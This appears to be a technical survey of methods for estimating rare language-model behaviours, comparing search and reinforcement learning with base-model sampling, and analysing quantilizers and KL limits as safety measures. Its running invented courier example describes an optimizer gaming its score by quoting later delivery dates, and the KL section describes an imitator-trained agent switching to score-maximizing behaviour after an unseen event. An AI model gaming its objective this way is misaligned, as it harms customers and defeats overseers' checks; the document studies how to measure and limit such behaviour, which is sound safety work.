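Weighted ensemble sampling does not require an altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted the method from simulations of molecules. The base model generates all the text, but the procedure pauses at checkpoints and sorts the partial texts into groups. It copies texts in small groups and removes texts from large ones until each group has about the same number, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.

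Suppose the invented strategy takes three steps, each with probability 1/100 given the previous ones, and the analysts start 10,000 plans with a weight of 1/10,000 each. About 100 plans take the first step, with a total weight of 1/100. There are now two groups, so the procedure turns these 100 plans into 5,000 copies that share the same total weight. About 50 of the copies take the second step. There are now three groups, so these 50 become 3,333 copies with a total weight of 1/10,000. About 33 of those take the third step, and their weights add up to 1/1,000,000.

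The standard error in this example is about 25%, whereas 10,000 ordinary plans would have only a 1% chance of including even one hit. The estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, because the procedure picks texts to copy in proportion to their weights, which leaves each text's expected total weight unchanged.

However, a weighted ensemble can only copy beginnings that appear among its samples. If the strategy depends on one choice with a probability of one in a million, 99% of runs with 10,000 plans will never produce that choice and so will have nothing to copy. An altered model can make such a choice common in a single step. Weighted ensembles are better suited to strategies whose improbability is spread over many steps, as is the search over several rounds that can find such strategies.

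Liu and colleagues tested the method with the same 33-million-parameter story model. For one prompt, they estimated the probability of a harmful continuation from 1,048,576 ordinary samples and used the result, $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$, as the reference value. They then ran each method with 40 random seeds, using 14,336 samples per run. The last row of the table shows the calculated performance of ordinary sampling with the same number of samples.

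| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation across runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Steered activations | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by event score | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, groups by activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
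| Ordinary sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% |

The mean estimates can't be used to rank the methods. Even for the version with the smallest spread, the mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. The reference value is also based on only about 13 hits, so the true probability could be from about $0.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

The spread of the estimates is more informative. For the best weighted ensemble, the standard deviation was larger than the probability itself, and the method was only as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. By this measure, twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steered activations did worse than ordinary sampling. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because a few very high estimates can dominate a standard deviation, and both methods returned zero far less often than ordinary sampling would. Still, any single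 run of these methods could be badly wrong.

The method's efficiency depended heavily on how it grouped partial texts. A score for the event itself is a poor guide early in a story, and grouping by that score throughout was worth only 0.38 times as many ordinary samples. The best version grouped texts by the model's internal activations until the eighth checkpoint and by the score after that. Liu and colleagues tried many arrangements, so luck may account for some of the best one's advantage. They also tested two larger models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. The main results for the eight-billion-parameter model cover events with probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which are common enough to estimate by ordinary sampling.

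Samples from weighted ensembles remain usable if the definition of the event changes. Liu and colleagues ran each method for one threshold on a harmfulness score and then lowered the threshold, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. With the same samples, weighted ensembles with activation-based groups gave an estimate within about 2% of the new reference value. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo and steered activations gave estimates about 60% too low, because their altered models had concentrated sampling on the original event.

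The courier's analysts could use this to estimate the probabilities of "quote dates so late that nothing can be late" and "quote later dates" from a single set of samples. They would still have to write both definitions beforehand.

### Editing complete texts

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, make rare texts more common by tilting the model's distribution towards them. If $\phi(y)$ is a numerical score for a text and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt, the tilted distribution is

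$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\, p(y)}{Z(\lambda)}$$

where $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. For the courier, $\phi$ could be minus the number of days a plan adds to each quote. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the tilt would make a plan that adds ten days about 148 times as probable, relative to a plan that adds none, as it was before.

To sample from this distribution, they cut a complete text at a random point and have a model write a new ending. A fixed rule accepts or rejects the new version, so that over many steps the texts follow the tilted distribution. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a modification of the previous one. They run chains at several strengths of tilt and combine the samples with weights that convert them back to the base model's distribution.

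Each text shares its beginning with the one before it, so a chain can spend a long time on one route and never find another. Yang and colleagues tried this method on their single-token events. It was accurate for moderately common ones but found no hits for events below about $10^{-5}$, even with 1.38 times the compute of their own method. Comparing it with their own method could have biased their assessment, but an absence of hits leaves little room for interpretation.

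Dorman and colleagues studied readability and text probability in stories from a model with eight million parameters. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the readability experiment with 6.68 million generated texts and used the next-token probabilities to reduce the noise. A learned function predicted from each partial text whether the finished text would fall in a given readability range. They then averaged these predictions over all possible next tokens, instead of using only the token the model picked. This reduced the median variance by 12%, equivalent to generating about 900,000 extra texts.

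The same idea worked much better for estimating how often a phrase appears. For half of the phrases that Re and colleagues could estimate well enough to compare, it needed at most 1.3% of the compute of ordinary sampling. Next-token probabilities give the chance that a phrase comes next almost directly, whereas readability depends on the whole text. A strategy is more like readability, so the large gains for tokens and phrases are probably a poor guide to how well these methods could work for plans.

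### Rare prompts are a different problem

Some researchers who study rare events estimate how often unusual prompts occur, rather than how often a fixed prompt leads to unusual text. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2025) estimated the probability that a randomly drawn input makes a given token the model's most probable next one. In the courier example, the equivalent would be the share of companies' requests that make later dates the model's first choice. A strategy that is the first choice for only one request in a million can still have a probability of 20% for the request being studied.

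Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* has had several successors. One of them, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), uses adaptive multilevel splitting. This method raises a score threshold in stages. At each stage it discards the samples below the threshold, copies the rest, and randomly varies the copies while keeping them above the threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. If half survive each time, 20 stages reach a probability of about one in a million. With 1,000 samples per stage, the standard error would be about 14% of the estimate if the copies were independent. The method also works for outputs, provided there is a score that rises steadily towards the event and a way to vary a text slightly.

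Tail extrapolation uses the highest values in a small set to predict the most extreme values in a larger one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimated a behaviour's probability for each of many prompts, then extrapolated from the riskiest prompts to much larger numbers of prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that the paper used the probability of one fixed text as a proxy for the behaviour's probability, to reduce sampling. As with the courier plan, one text's probability can be far below that of its class.

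Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with importance-sampling estimates for 7,725 reworded requests. They used 30% of them to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share $F(\tau)$ of requests has a probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if one courier request in 10,000 gives the later-dates strategy a probability above 1%, the chance of finding at least one such request among 10,000 is 63%. The predictions matched the remaining requests well, but those were rewordings of the same 309 originals, so the test was easier than predicting risk on unrelated requests. This extrapolation also can't estimate the strategy's probability for the courier's own prompt.

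### What these methods would need for a strategy

None of the experiments above estimated the probability of a plan's strategy or of an agent's course of action. Yang and colleagues give autonomous agents as their motivation, but their texts had at most 50 tokens. Angell and colleagues give formulas for models that reason before answering and for multi-turn conversations, but they don't test either. The table compares the main methods by what they require and by the rarest events for which tests provide a usable reference value.

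| Method | Access to the model | Guide towards the event | Rarest tested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered activations | Activations and token probabilities | Examples with and without the behaviour | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Altered weights | Weights | Stand-in score that training can increase | About 10⁻⁹, for single tokens |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Token probabilities | Learned score for partial texts | About 10⁻⁵ |
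| Weighted ensemble | Ability to continue partial texts | Score or activations for partial texts | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Tilted distributions | Ability to continue partial texts | Score for complete texts | About 10⁻⁵, for single tokens |

None of these would work with a service that returns only finished replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a sequential method for models whose internals are hidden. It also breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones, but it defines events as regions of a continuous space instead of sets of texts, so it wouldn't directly give a class probability.

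Using the search's own score, the predicted number of late parcels, as a guide for the courier strategy could send most of the samples towards ordinary plans, because hiring drivers also improves that score. The number of days added to quoted dates is more specific, but it stays at zero until the plan mentions dates. The analysts could instead continue each partial plan 20 times and count how many continuations use later dates. This would approximate the ideal twist, although 20 continuations can't distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

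The judge's mistakes matter more here than the small number of samples might suggest. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would label the base model's plans as hits, including false hits. In the example with one route, an ordinary plan from the altered model has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly counts one such plan among 100 samples, the estimate rises by 2 percentage points, which is 20,000 times the true probability. With only about 50 hits, a person can reread them all. Hits with large weights deserve a close look, because a large weight means that the judge has made an error or the altered model has neglected a route.

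Long outputs have been tested least. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its plan, and the weight has to include all of them. At the invented variation of 0.1 nats per token, the effective sample size for 4,000 tokens would be about $10^{-18}$ of the actual number of samples. Switching back to the base model early would avoid this problem only if the strategy depends on the first part of the reasoning.

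When an agent interacts with customers or databases, the probability of each reply it receives cancels out of the weight because, given the same history, that probability is the same whichever model is acting. Angell and colleagues' formula for conversations therefore includes only the model's own turns. The analysts would need to run the altered agent with live or simulated customers, but they wouldn't need to know how probable the customers' replies were.

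Before relying on one of these methods, the analysts could test it on a more common version of the strategy. If the base model quotes later dates in 0.5% of its plans, 10,000 ordinary samples will contain about 50 such plans, enough to show whether the method's estimate is far off. They could then apply the method to the extreme version, using several altered models built from different examples or hints. If the estimates differ by much more than their estimated errors, at least one altered model is probably missing a way that the base model arrives at the strategy.

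Ordinary samples can also put an upper limit on the probability of any routes that the altered models missed. If 100,000 plans from the base model contain no hits, all the routes together have a probability of at most about 0.003%. An importance sampling estimate of one in a million is below that limit, but so is a true probability of one in 50,000. To rule out the higher figure, the analysts would have to draw more ordinary samples or give good reasons to believe that the altered models covered every important route.

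## Compare with what repeated sampling shows about search and training

Researchers have sampled base models hundreds or thousands of times per problem to see whether search or reinforcement learning produces anything the base model couldn't. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have counted how many base-model samples share the strategy of a search's result. Studies of search mostly compare scores, and studies of training mostly compare correct answers. One obstacle, which *SeaEvo* (2026) describes, is that search systems usually store programs and their scores without recording the ideas behind them, so several versions of one idea can look like progress.

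### Independent samples against a full search

Gideoni and colleagues compared search with plain sampling on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, in which a program has to construct an object that scores as well as possible. They spent $20 per problem on each of three methods. ShinkaEvolve selects earlier programs partly by score and has models improve them. Independent sampling drew 2,000 programs from one prompt and kept the best. The third method also built on earlier programs but didn't select them by score. It put three randomly chosen working programs from the previous round into each new prompt.

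Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the loop did so on six. When packing 26 circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached a total radius of 2.63598, the loop 2.63590 and independent sampling 2.632. For the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, both simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve had found 593, probably with a much larger budget.

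So for several of these problems, the base model can reach the search's score without any selection between rounds. The comparison has some weaknesses. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and ShinkaEvolve used two smaller models alongside the one that the simple methods used. The loop's prompts also included the earlier programs' scores, which introduces some selection. Independent sampling did worse on machine learning competitions, where it matched or beat a specialised search system in only two out of ten, while the loop did so in six.

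How people set up a problem could matter more than the method they use to solve it. On one of the nine problems, where lower values are better, all three methods reached 0.3521, then 0.3482 after Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a wider class of functions. In the invented courier example, a similar decision is whether plans may change the quoted dates. If they may not, neither search nor sampling will return the strategy of quoting later dates.

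### What changes between rounds

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 search runs of 100 iterations each, across four systems and 16 tasks. A model labelled every edit with one or more of nine types, such as fixing a bug, changing the program's structure or tuning a constant. Its labels agreed well with those of a person who labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's labels (kappa 0.77). Tuning constants was the most common type, but edits that included a structural change had about 1.5 times the odds of a higher score compared with edits that didn't.

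To see how much tuning alone could achieve, they took programs from the middle of runs, kept each program's structure fixed and let an automatic optimiser adjust the constants, with 24 evaluations per program. This matched or beat the best score of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. So on these mathematical tasks, the later part of a search often achieves no more than tuning the constants would.

If the courier search behaved the same way, it might come up with quoting later dates in round 10 and spend the remaining 90 rounds finding that nine extra days score best. The final plan would be more unusual than the one in round 10, but its strategy would be the same. The tuning experiment doesn't show how probable the structure of the mid-run program was, because search had already shaped that program.

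The best programs were only a few edits from the starting program, with a median of six on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests. The number of edits is a poor measure of their probability, which depends on how likely each edit was.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 programs that had set a new best score and reran the prompt behind each one ten times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but the median replay reached 76% of the original's score. This measures the last step given its context, but by score instead of strategy. A program with 76% of the score may use the same algorithm with worse constants or a different algorithm. Grouping the replays by algorithm would distinguish the two.

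Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found a similar preference for small steps in searches by 15 models on eight tasks. The most successful searches made frequent small improvements within a narrowing region. The difference between new solutions and earlier ones didn't predict the final score. These findings give some reason to expect that a successful search ends near solutions it found much earlier, though the distance between two solutions isn't a probability.

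### Building on the best program so far

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, make a closer comparison between Hill Sampling and repeated sampling, using the same model and number of samples for both. Hill Sampling draws a batch of edits to the best program found so far, runs them all, and adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well as that program. Their version of repeated sampling always edits the original program. They tested both methods on three problems, each with a different open model and three runs per method.

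On circle packing, Hill Sampling beat repeated sampling. It reached a total radius of 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, and reached the same best score without the starting program and its hints. On a problem about sums and differences of finite sets of integers, the methods didn't differ significantly, and each method's best run reached the same score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's.

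Search and repeated sampling most likely tied because both were missing the same strategy, rather than because building on the best program added nothing. The starting program considered only integers below 250, while the best known solutions are sparse sets whose largest members may be in the millions. Beck and colleagues later removed the starting program, switched to another model and mentioned the sparse form in the prompt. Hill Sampling then reached 99% of AlphaEvolve's score. They made these changes together, so the effect of the hint alone is unknown.

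### What equal scores imply

When one of 2,000 independent programs matches the search's score, the base model reaches that score in roughly 0.05% of samples, though an estimate from a single match is very uncertain. This rate measures how hard the score is to reach, but it doesn't identify the strategy. In the courier example, independent samples could match the search's score every time by hiring drivers, even if the later-dates strategy had a probability of one in a million.

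Unequal scores don't imply different strategies either. Two circle packings whose radii sum to 2.63590 and 2.63598 might be the same arrangement with slightly different circle sizes. A strategy can also be common but rarely reach a record score. Suppose 20% of base programs use some algorithm, and one in 10,000 of those has constants good enough for the record. A set of 2,000 base programs would miss the record 96% of the time, even though about 400 of them would use the winning algorithm. Anyone comparing only the best scores would wrongly conclude that search had found a strategy the base model couldn't produce.

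One could largely answer the strategy question with the programs that Gideoni and colleagues drew independently. For each problem, one could mix the search's best program with the 2,000 independent ones, hide the scores and have a judge group them by algorithm. At the rate Lee and colleagues paid for judging, all nine problems would cost about $13, or somewhat more if the programs are longer than the solutions they grouped. If no independent program shared the search's algorithm, that algorithm's probability would be at most about 0.15%. This limit would apply only to the sampling settings Gideoni and colleagues used, which included a top-p of 0.95.

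### Move 37

The best-known example of search choosing an option to which its own model gave a low probability comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished expert commentators. According to DeepMind, a network trained to predict human players' moves gave that move a probability of one in 10,000.

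AlphaGo used those predictions to guide its search without being bound by them. At each step of the search, it explored the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average result of the continuations explored so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves and $c$ is a constant. The second term is small for an improbable move, but it grows while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually tries the improbable move too. If the results are good, $Q(a)$ is high and the search returns to that move. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has explored most.

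The probability is much easier to measure here than for a courier plan, because a move is one of about 325 empty points on the board and has no alternative wordings to add up. The figure of one in 10,000 is also conditional on the 36 moves already played, so it is the probability of a last step given its context. Repeated sampling could plausibly find the move too, since 10,000 independent draws from the network would include it about 63% of the time. Move 37 therefore shows that search can pick out an unlikely option because it leads to good results, but not that search can find options that sampling never would.

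### Base models catch up with more attempts

Studies of training usually rely on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If a single sample solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems. With $n$ samples of which $m$ are correct, the usual estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

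which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a correct one.

Which of two models scores higher can change as $k$ grows. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of samples and the second in 1%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. With eight samples, the models are about level, at 51% for the base model and 50% for the trained one. With 128 samples, the base model reaches 86% and the trained one is still at 50%.

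Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). The trained models led at $k = 1$, but the base models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at $k = 128$. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a competition test, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

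Their sampling results support the claim that the base models can solve nearly all the problems the trained models can. They also concluded that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models, but this goes further than the results support. A base model might solve a problem by trying every case and the trained model by a short proof, and pass@k would be the same if both always succeeded.

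The pattern isn't universal. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models on mathematics and found that pass@1024 often fell on mathematical tests. But on BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. The results also depend on the training method. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning left some previously solvable problems unsolved within the samples drawn, whereas evolution strategies, which test random changes to a model's weights, reduced the number of unsolved problems.

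### Were the newly solved problems out of reach?

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

However, these problems were not very hard for the base model. Du and colleagues counted a problem as unsolved if the base model failed when it always picked the most probable token. A single random sample from the same model was right 23.5% of the time on average, and 16 samples included a correct answer for 91% of the problems. This is good evidence that training made existing successes more reliable, but weak evidence about solutions with a probability of one in a thousand or less, because the selection method mostly found problems that the base model had narrowly missed.

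*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers per problem. Problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain in accuracy, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Of 144 physics cases in which only the trained model had solved the problem, only 3.5% held up after resampling or reading the answers. This is roughly what one would expect from so few attempts, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

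At tight length limits, most of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished its answer within the limit. The starting models closed much of the gap when they had more tokens. Length limits can make a strategy look rare for the same reason.

### From no successes to 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) present the strongest case on the other side in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a newly invented syntax, so that no model could have seen solutions during training. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts. After training on 742 other puzzles from the family, it solved all of them.

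Rewarding only complete solutions had failed because there were none to reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding the share of test cases that each program passed. That reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

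The base model's failure doesn't rule out a small probability of success. With no success in 128 attempts, the upper limit for a single problem is 2.3%. If all 100 problems got 128 attempts, the limit on the average success rate is about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. Training involved far more attempts, about 350,000 over 450 steps at the study's default of 768 per step. The first stage also rewarded partial progress, much as a search over several rounds can build on a promising partial plan. So the result shows that training can make a solution reliable even when none of 128 samples per problem succeeds, but it doesn't show that the solution had zero probability at the start.

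Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides are often describing different starting points. Reinforcement learning can make complete solutions more frequent if the base model sometimes produces them, but if the model can carry out every step and almost never combines them, training may fail until something makes complete solutions appear. In experiments with small models, reinforcement learning failed to improve some models that had mastered every step, because they never sampled a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples made large gains possible. Qu also notes that no finite sample can distinguish a zero probability from a very small one, so it is more useful to ask whether solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts.

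This makes the dispute more a question of how probable a solution is than of whether it lies "outside" the base model. A model that gives every token some probability also gives every text some probability, so no solution is strictly outside it unless truncation rules that solution out. It is more useful to ask whether the solution's probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a billion, which 128 samples can't settle.

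### Lucky guesses and Cover@τ

A large $k$ also rewards guessing. If a problem's answer is one of 30 numbers, a model that picks among them at random has a 98.7% chance of being right at least once in 128 attempts. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Beyond Pass@k*. The test answers took only 30 values, and the base model's pass@k reached 100% with 8,192 samples, which they attribute to the small number of possible answers.

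Their remedy is Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion $\tau$ of samples is correct. They proved that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure. If $G(\tau)$ is Cover@τ, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

The weights concentrate on values of $\tau$ near zero as $k$ grows. At $k = 128$, 95% of the weight is on values below 2.3%, so pass@128 mostly reflects whether a model has any chance of success.

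Averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model got at least 20% of its samples right on 14.9% of problems, and at least 80% right on 1.1%. A version trained with a common form of reinforcement learning did better at both thresholds, with 22.7% and 12.0%.

Cover@τ is a sensible way to compare how dependable models are, but it would be the wrong measure for the courier question. A threshold of 20% removes lucky guesses, but it also removes every real solution that the base model finds in under 20% of its samples. Someone looking for rare strategies needs to keep those solutions and check the reasoning behind them. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for 25 school mathematics problems that the base model had solved in under 5% of its samples. On 24 of them, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. So guessing explains little of the base model's success on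 that test, though it may explain much of its success on problems with few possible answers.

### From correct answers to strategies

Even with all the guesses removed, pass@k measures the probability of a correct answer. That probability combines how often the model uses each strategy with how well it carries the strategy out. If $a_c$ is the chance of being right when using strategy $c$, then

$$p = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, a_c$$

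Suppose a base model tries algebra on a geometry problem 99% of the time and is right in 10% of those attempts. It uses a geometric argument the other 1% of the time and is right in 90% of those, so its overall success rate is 10.8%. One kind of training might make the algebra more careful, raising its accuracy to 60%. Another might leave both accuracies unchanged and raise the share of geometric arguments to 63%. Both give a success rate of about 60% and almost identical pass@k curves, although only the second made the rare strategy common.

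Sorting the samples by strategy would separate these cases, provided one keeps the wrong answers. In the example, geometric arguments make up 8.3% of the base model's correct answers but only 1% of all its answers. Discarding the wrong answers would overstate the strategy's probability by a factor of eight. It would understate the probability of a strategy that usually fails.

Cheng and colleagues did something similar for training. They sampled 16 responses from a base model and 16 from a trained version for each of 240 questions from six tests. They used a language model to extract each response's strategy, then grouped responses that set up the problem the same way and used the same key mechanism. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, in line with the drop in approaches that Lee and colleagues found. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses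 used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range.

A strategy missing from all 16 base samples could still be fairly common, with a probability of up to 17% even if it was chosen in advance. A second batch of base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Suppose the base model uses one strategy 80% of the time and ten others 2% of the time each. About 14.5% of its new responses would then use a strategy absent from the first 16, more than the trained model's 12.7%. The programming example is better evidence of a change, since binary search went from none of 16 samples to 11 of 16, but the base model could still have used it several per cent of the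 time.

How researchers build the groups also affects whether they can detect a new strategy. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) clusters a base model's samples by their internal representations and merges clusters that follow the same procedure, which left five strategies. A list built only from base samples omits any strategy that first appears after training or search, so the judge would need to assign such a solution to a leftover category instead of the nearest familiar one. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses a test whose automatic checker distinguishes different correct solutions. This removes the judge's errors, but two different solutions may still share a strategy.

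Existing pass@k experiments could supply most of the data for such a study. Many of them draw 1,024 or more samples per problem, so if a strategy chosen in advance appeared in none of them, its probability would be at most about 0.3%, assuming the judge made no errors. The researchers would group results separately for each problem, because a strategy that is common on one can be rare on another. They would also set aside a second batch of samples from the base model and count how many use a strategy missing from the first. If search or training produced missing strategies much more often than the second batch did, the limited number of base samples couldn't fully explain the difference.

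## Judge what a near-zero result says about risk

Suppose the courier company's analysts find that the invented later-dates strategy has a probability below one in a million in a fresh attempt. That number measures how often the model writes such a plan, while the harm depends on what the plan does to customers. Under some proposals for making AI systems safer, the number would still be a warning, because those proposals rely on a system staying close to what its base model would do.

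### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* makes the clearest case for caring about rarity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarises it in *New paper* (2015). A maximizer chooses the plan with the highest score. A quantilizer ranks the base model's plans by score, keeps the best ones until they make up a chosen fraction $q$ of the base probability, and draws one at random in proportion to its base probability. In one of MIRI's examples, a system with the goal of reducing cancer rates could do so by increasing some other fatal illness. A quantilizer would be less likely to choose that plan if the base model gives it very little probability.

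Restricting the draw to the top fraction divides the probability of each plan inside it by $q$ and reduces every other plan's probability to zero. A plan on the boundary may count only in part. If $P$ is the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's, then for any text $s$ and any strategy $c$

$$Q(s) \leq \frac{P(s)}{q} \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(c) = \sum_{s \in c} Q(s) \leq \frac{P(c)}{q}$$

Carey (2019) proves the first inequality for single actions, as a lemma in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Summing it over a strategy's wordings gives the second. When $q$ is 1%, a quantilizer returns a one-in-a-million strategy in at most one run out of 10,000.

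The company could approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans, keeping the ten with the best scores and returning one of the ten at random. On average, $1{,}000p$ of the plans use a strategy with probability $p$, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so the chance of returning a plan that uses the strategy is at most $100p$. Returning the single best plan would raise this limit to $1{,}000p$, the best-of-n limit.

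The safety guarantee follows from the same inequality. If $C(s) \geq 0$ is the harm a plan does that the score doesn't count, then

$$\sum_s Q(s)\,C(s) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_s P(s)\,C(s)$$

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the base model, and one that draws from the top 1% does at most 100 times. According to MIRI, no other method with the same limit on harm does better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this works without anyone having to trust any individual action.

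The guarantee is only useful if the base model does little harm on average. Suppose an extreme later-dates plan would cost customers \$1 million and the base model proposes it once in a million samples. The expected harm is \$1 per plan, and a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% can raise it to at most \$100. Now suppose a milder plan would cost them \$10,000 and the base model proposes it 5% of the time. The expected harm is \$500 and the guaranteed limit is \$50,000, which is more than the plan can cost, so the guarantee excludes nothing. If such plans also get the best scores, the quantilizer will return one every time.

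Carey shows that the guarantee also needs an upper limit on how much good a plan can do that isn't counted in the score. Otherwise, uncounted benefits can offset uncounted harms in the average. For example, if 1% of the base model's plans do \$10,000 of uncounted harm and another 1% do \$10,000 of uncounted good, the average is zero, but a quantilizer could still pick only the harmful ones. When uncounted effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee.

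MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The three-step route to later dates, where each step has a probability of 1/100, shows how repetition can weaken the limit. If a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% chooses among whole plans, it takes this route at most once in 10,000 runs. If it chooses each step separately, it could take the route every time, because each step can become up to 100 times more likely, which makes the whole route up to a million times more likely.

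Choosing $q$ is difficult too. *Embedded Agency* compares the setting to a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk of a failure that may come suddenly. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games where the score differed from what the designer wanted. They beat a maximizer on all three. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. This is modest evidence that limiting optimization helps, and weak evidence that it keeps many of the benefits of optimizing.

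### What a KL limit permits in a new situation

Reinforcement learning on language models often penalizes or limits KL divergence from the base model for a similar purpose. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a limit can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, a predictor that weighs many hypotheses about how people behave.

In their idealised version, each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts people's actions. A program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts. Some events never happen in the data, such as a flood at the courier's main depot. One hypothesis is that managers act sensibly, and another is that they act sensibly until the first flood and then do whatever gets the best score. Both have made the same predictions so far,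 so past data can't separate them.

If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the second hypothesis has about $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. Every hypothesis on the list has a counterpart like this. After the flood, the imitator therefore gives the score-maximizing behaviour a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, even if no manager would ever act that way. An agent trained for a high score can switch to that behaviour at a cost of

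$$D \lesssim \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}$$

When $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the probability is about one in a million, and the switch uses 13.9 nats once, however many actions follow. A limit of 20 nats on the whole run would allow the switch, even though that limit might look strict when spread over thousands of tokens.

The extra instructions must describe the score, the new event and a number that sets how much reward to aim for. They are short when the score and the event are simple. More training data barely helps, because there is nearly always a simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

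When a language model imitates people, a class probability reflects both how often people would propose such a plan and the model's uncertainty about what they would do. A probability of one in a million therefore doesn't mean that one manager in a million would propose the plan. In an unfamiliar situation, even a probability of one in a thousand might come entirely from the model's uncertainty.

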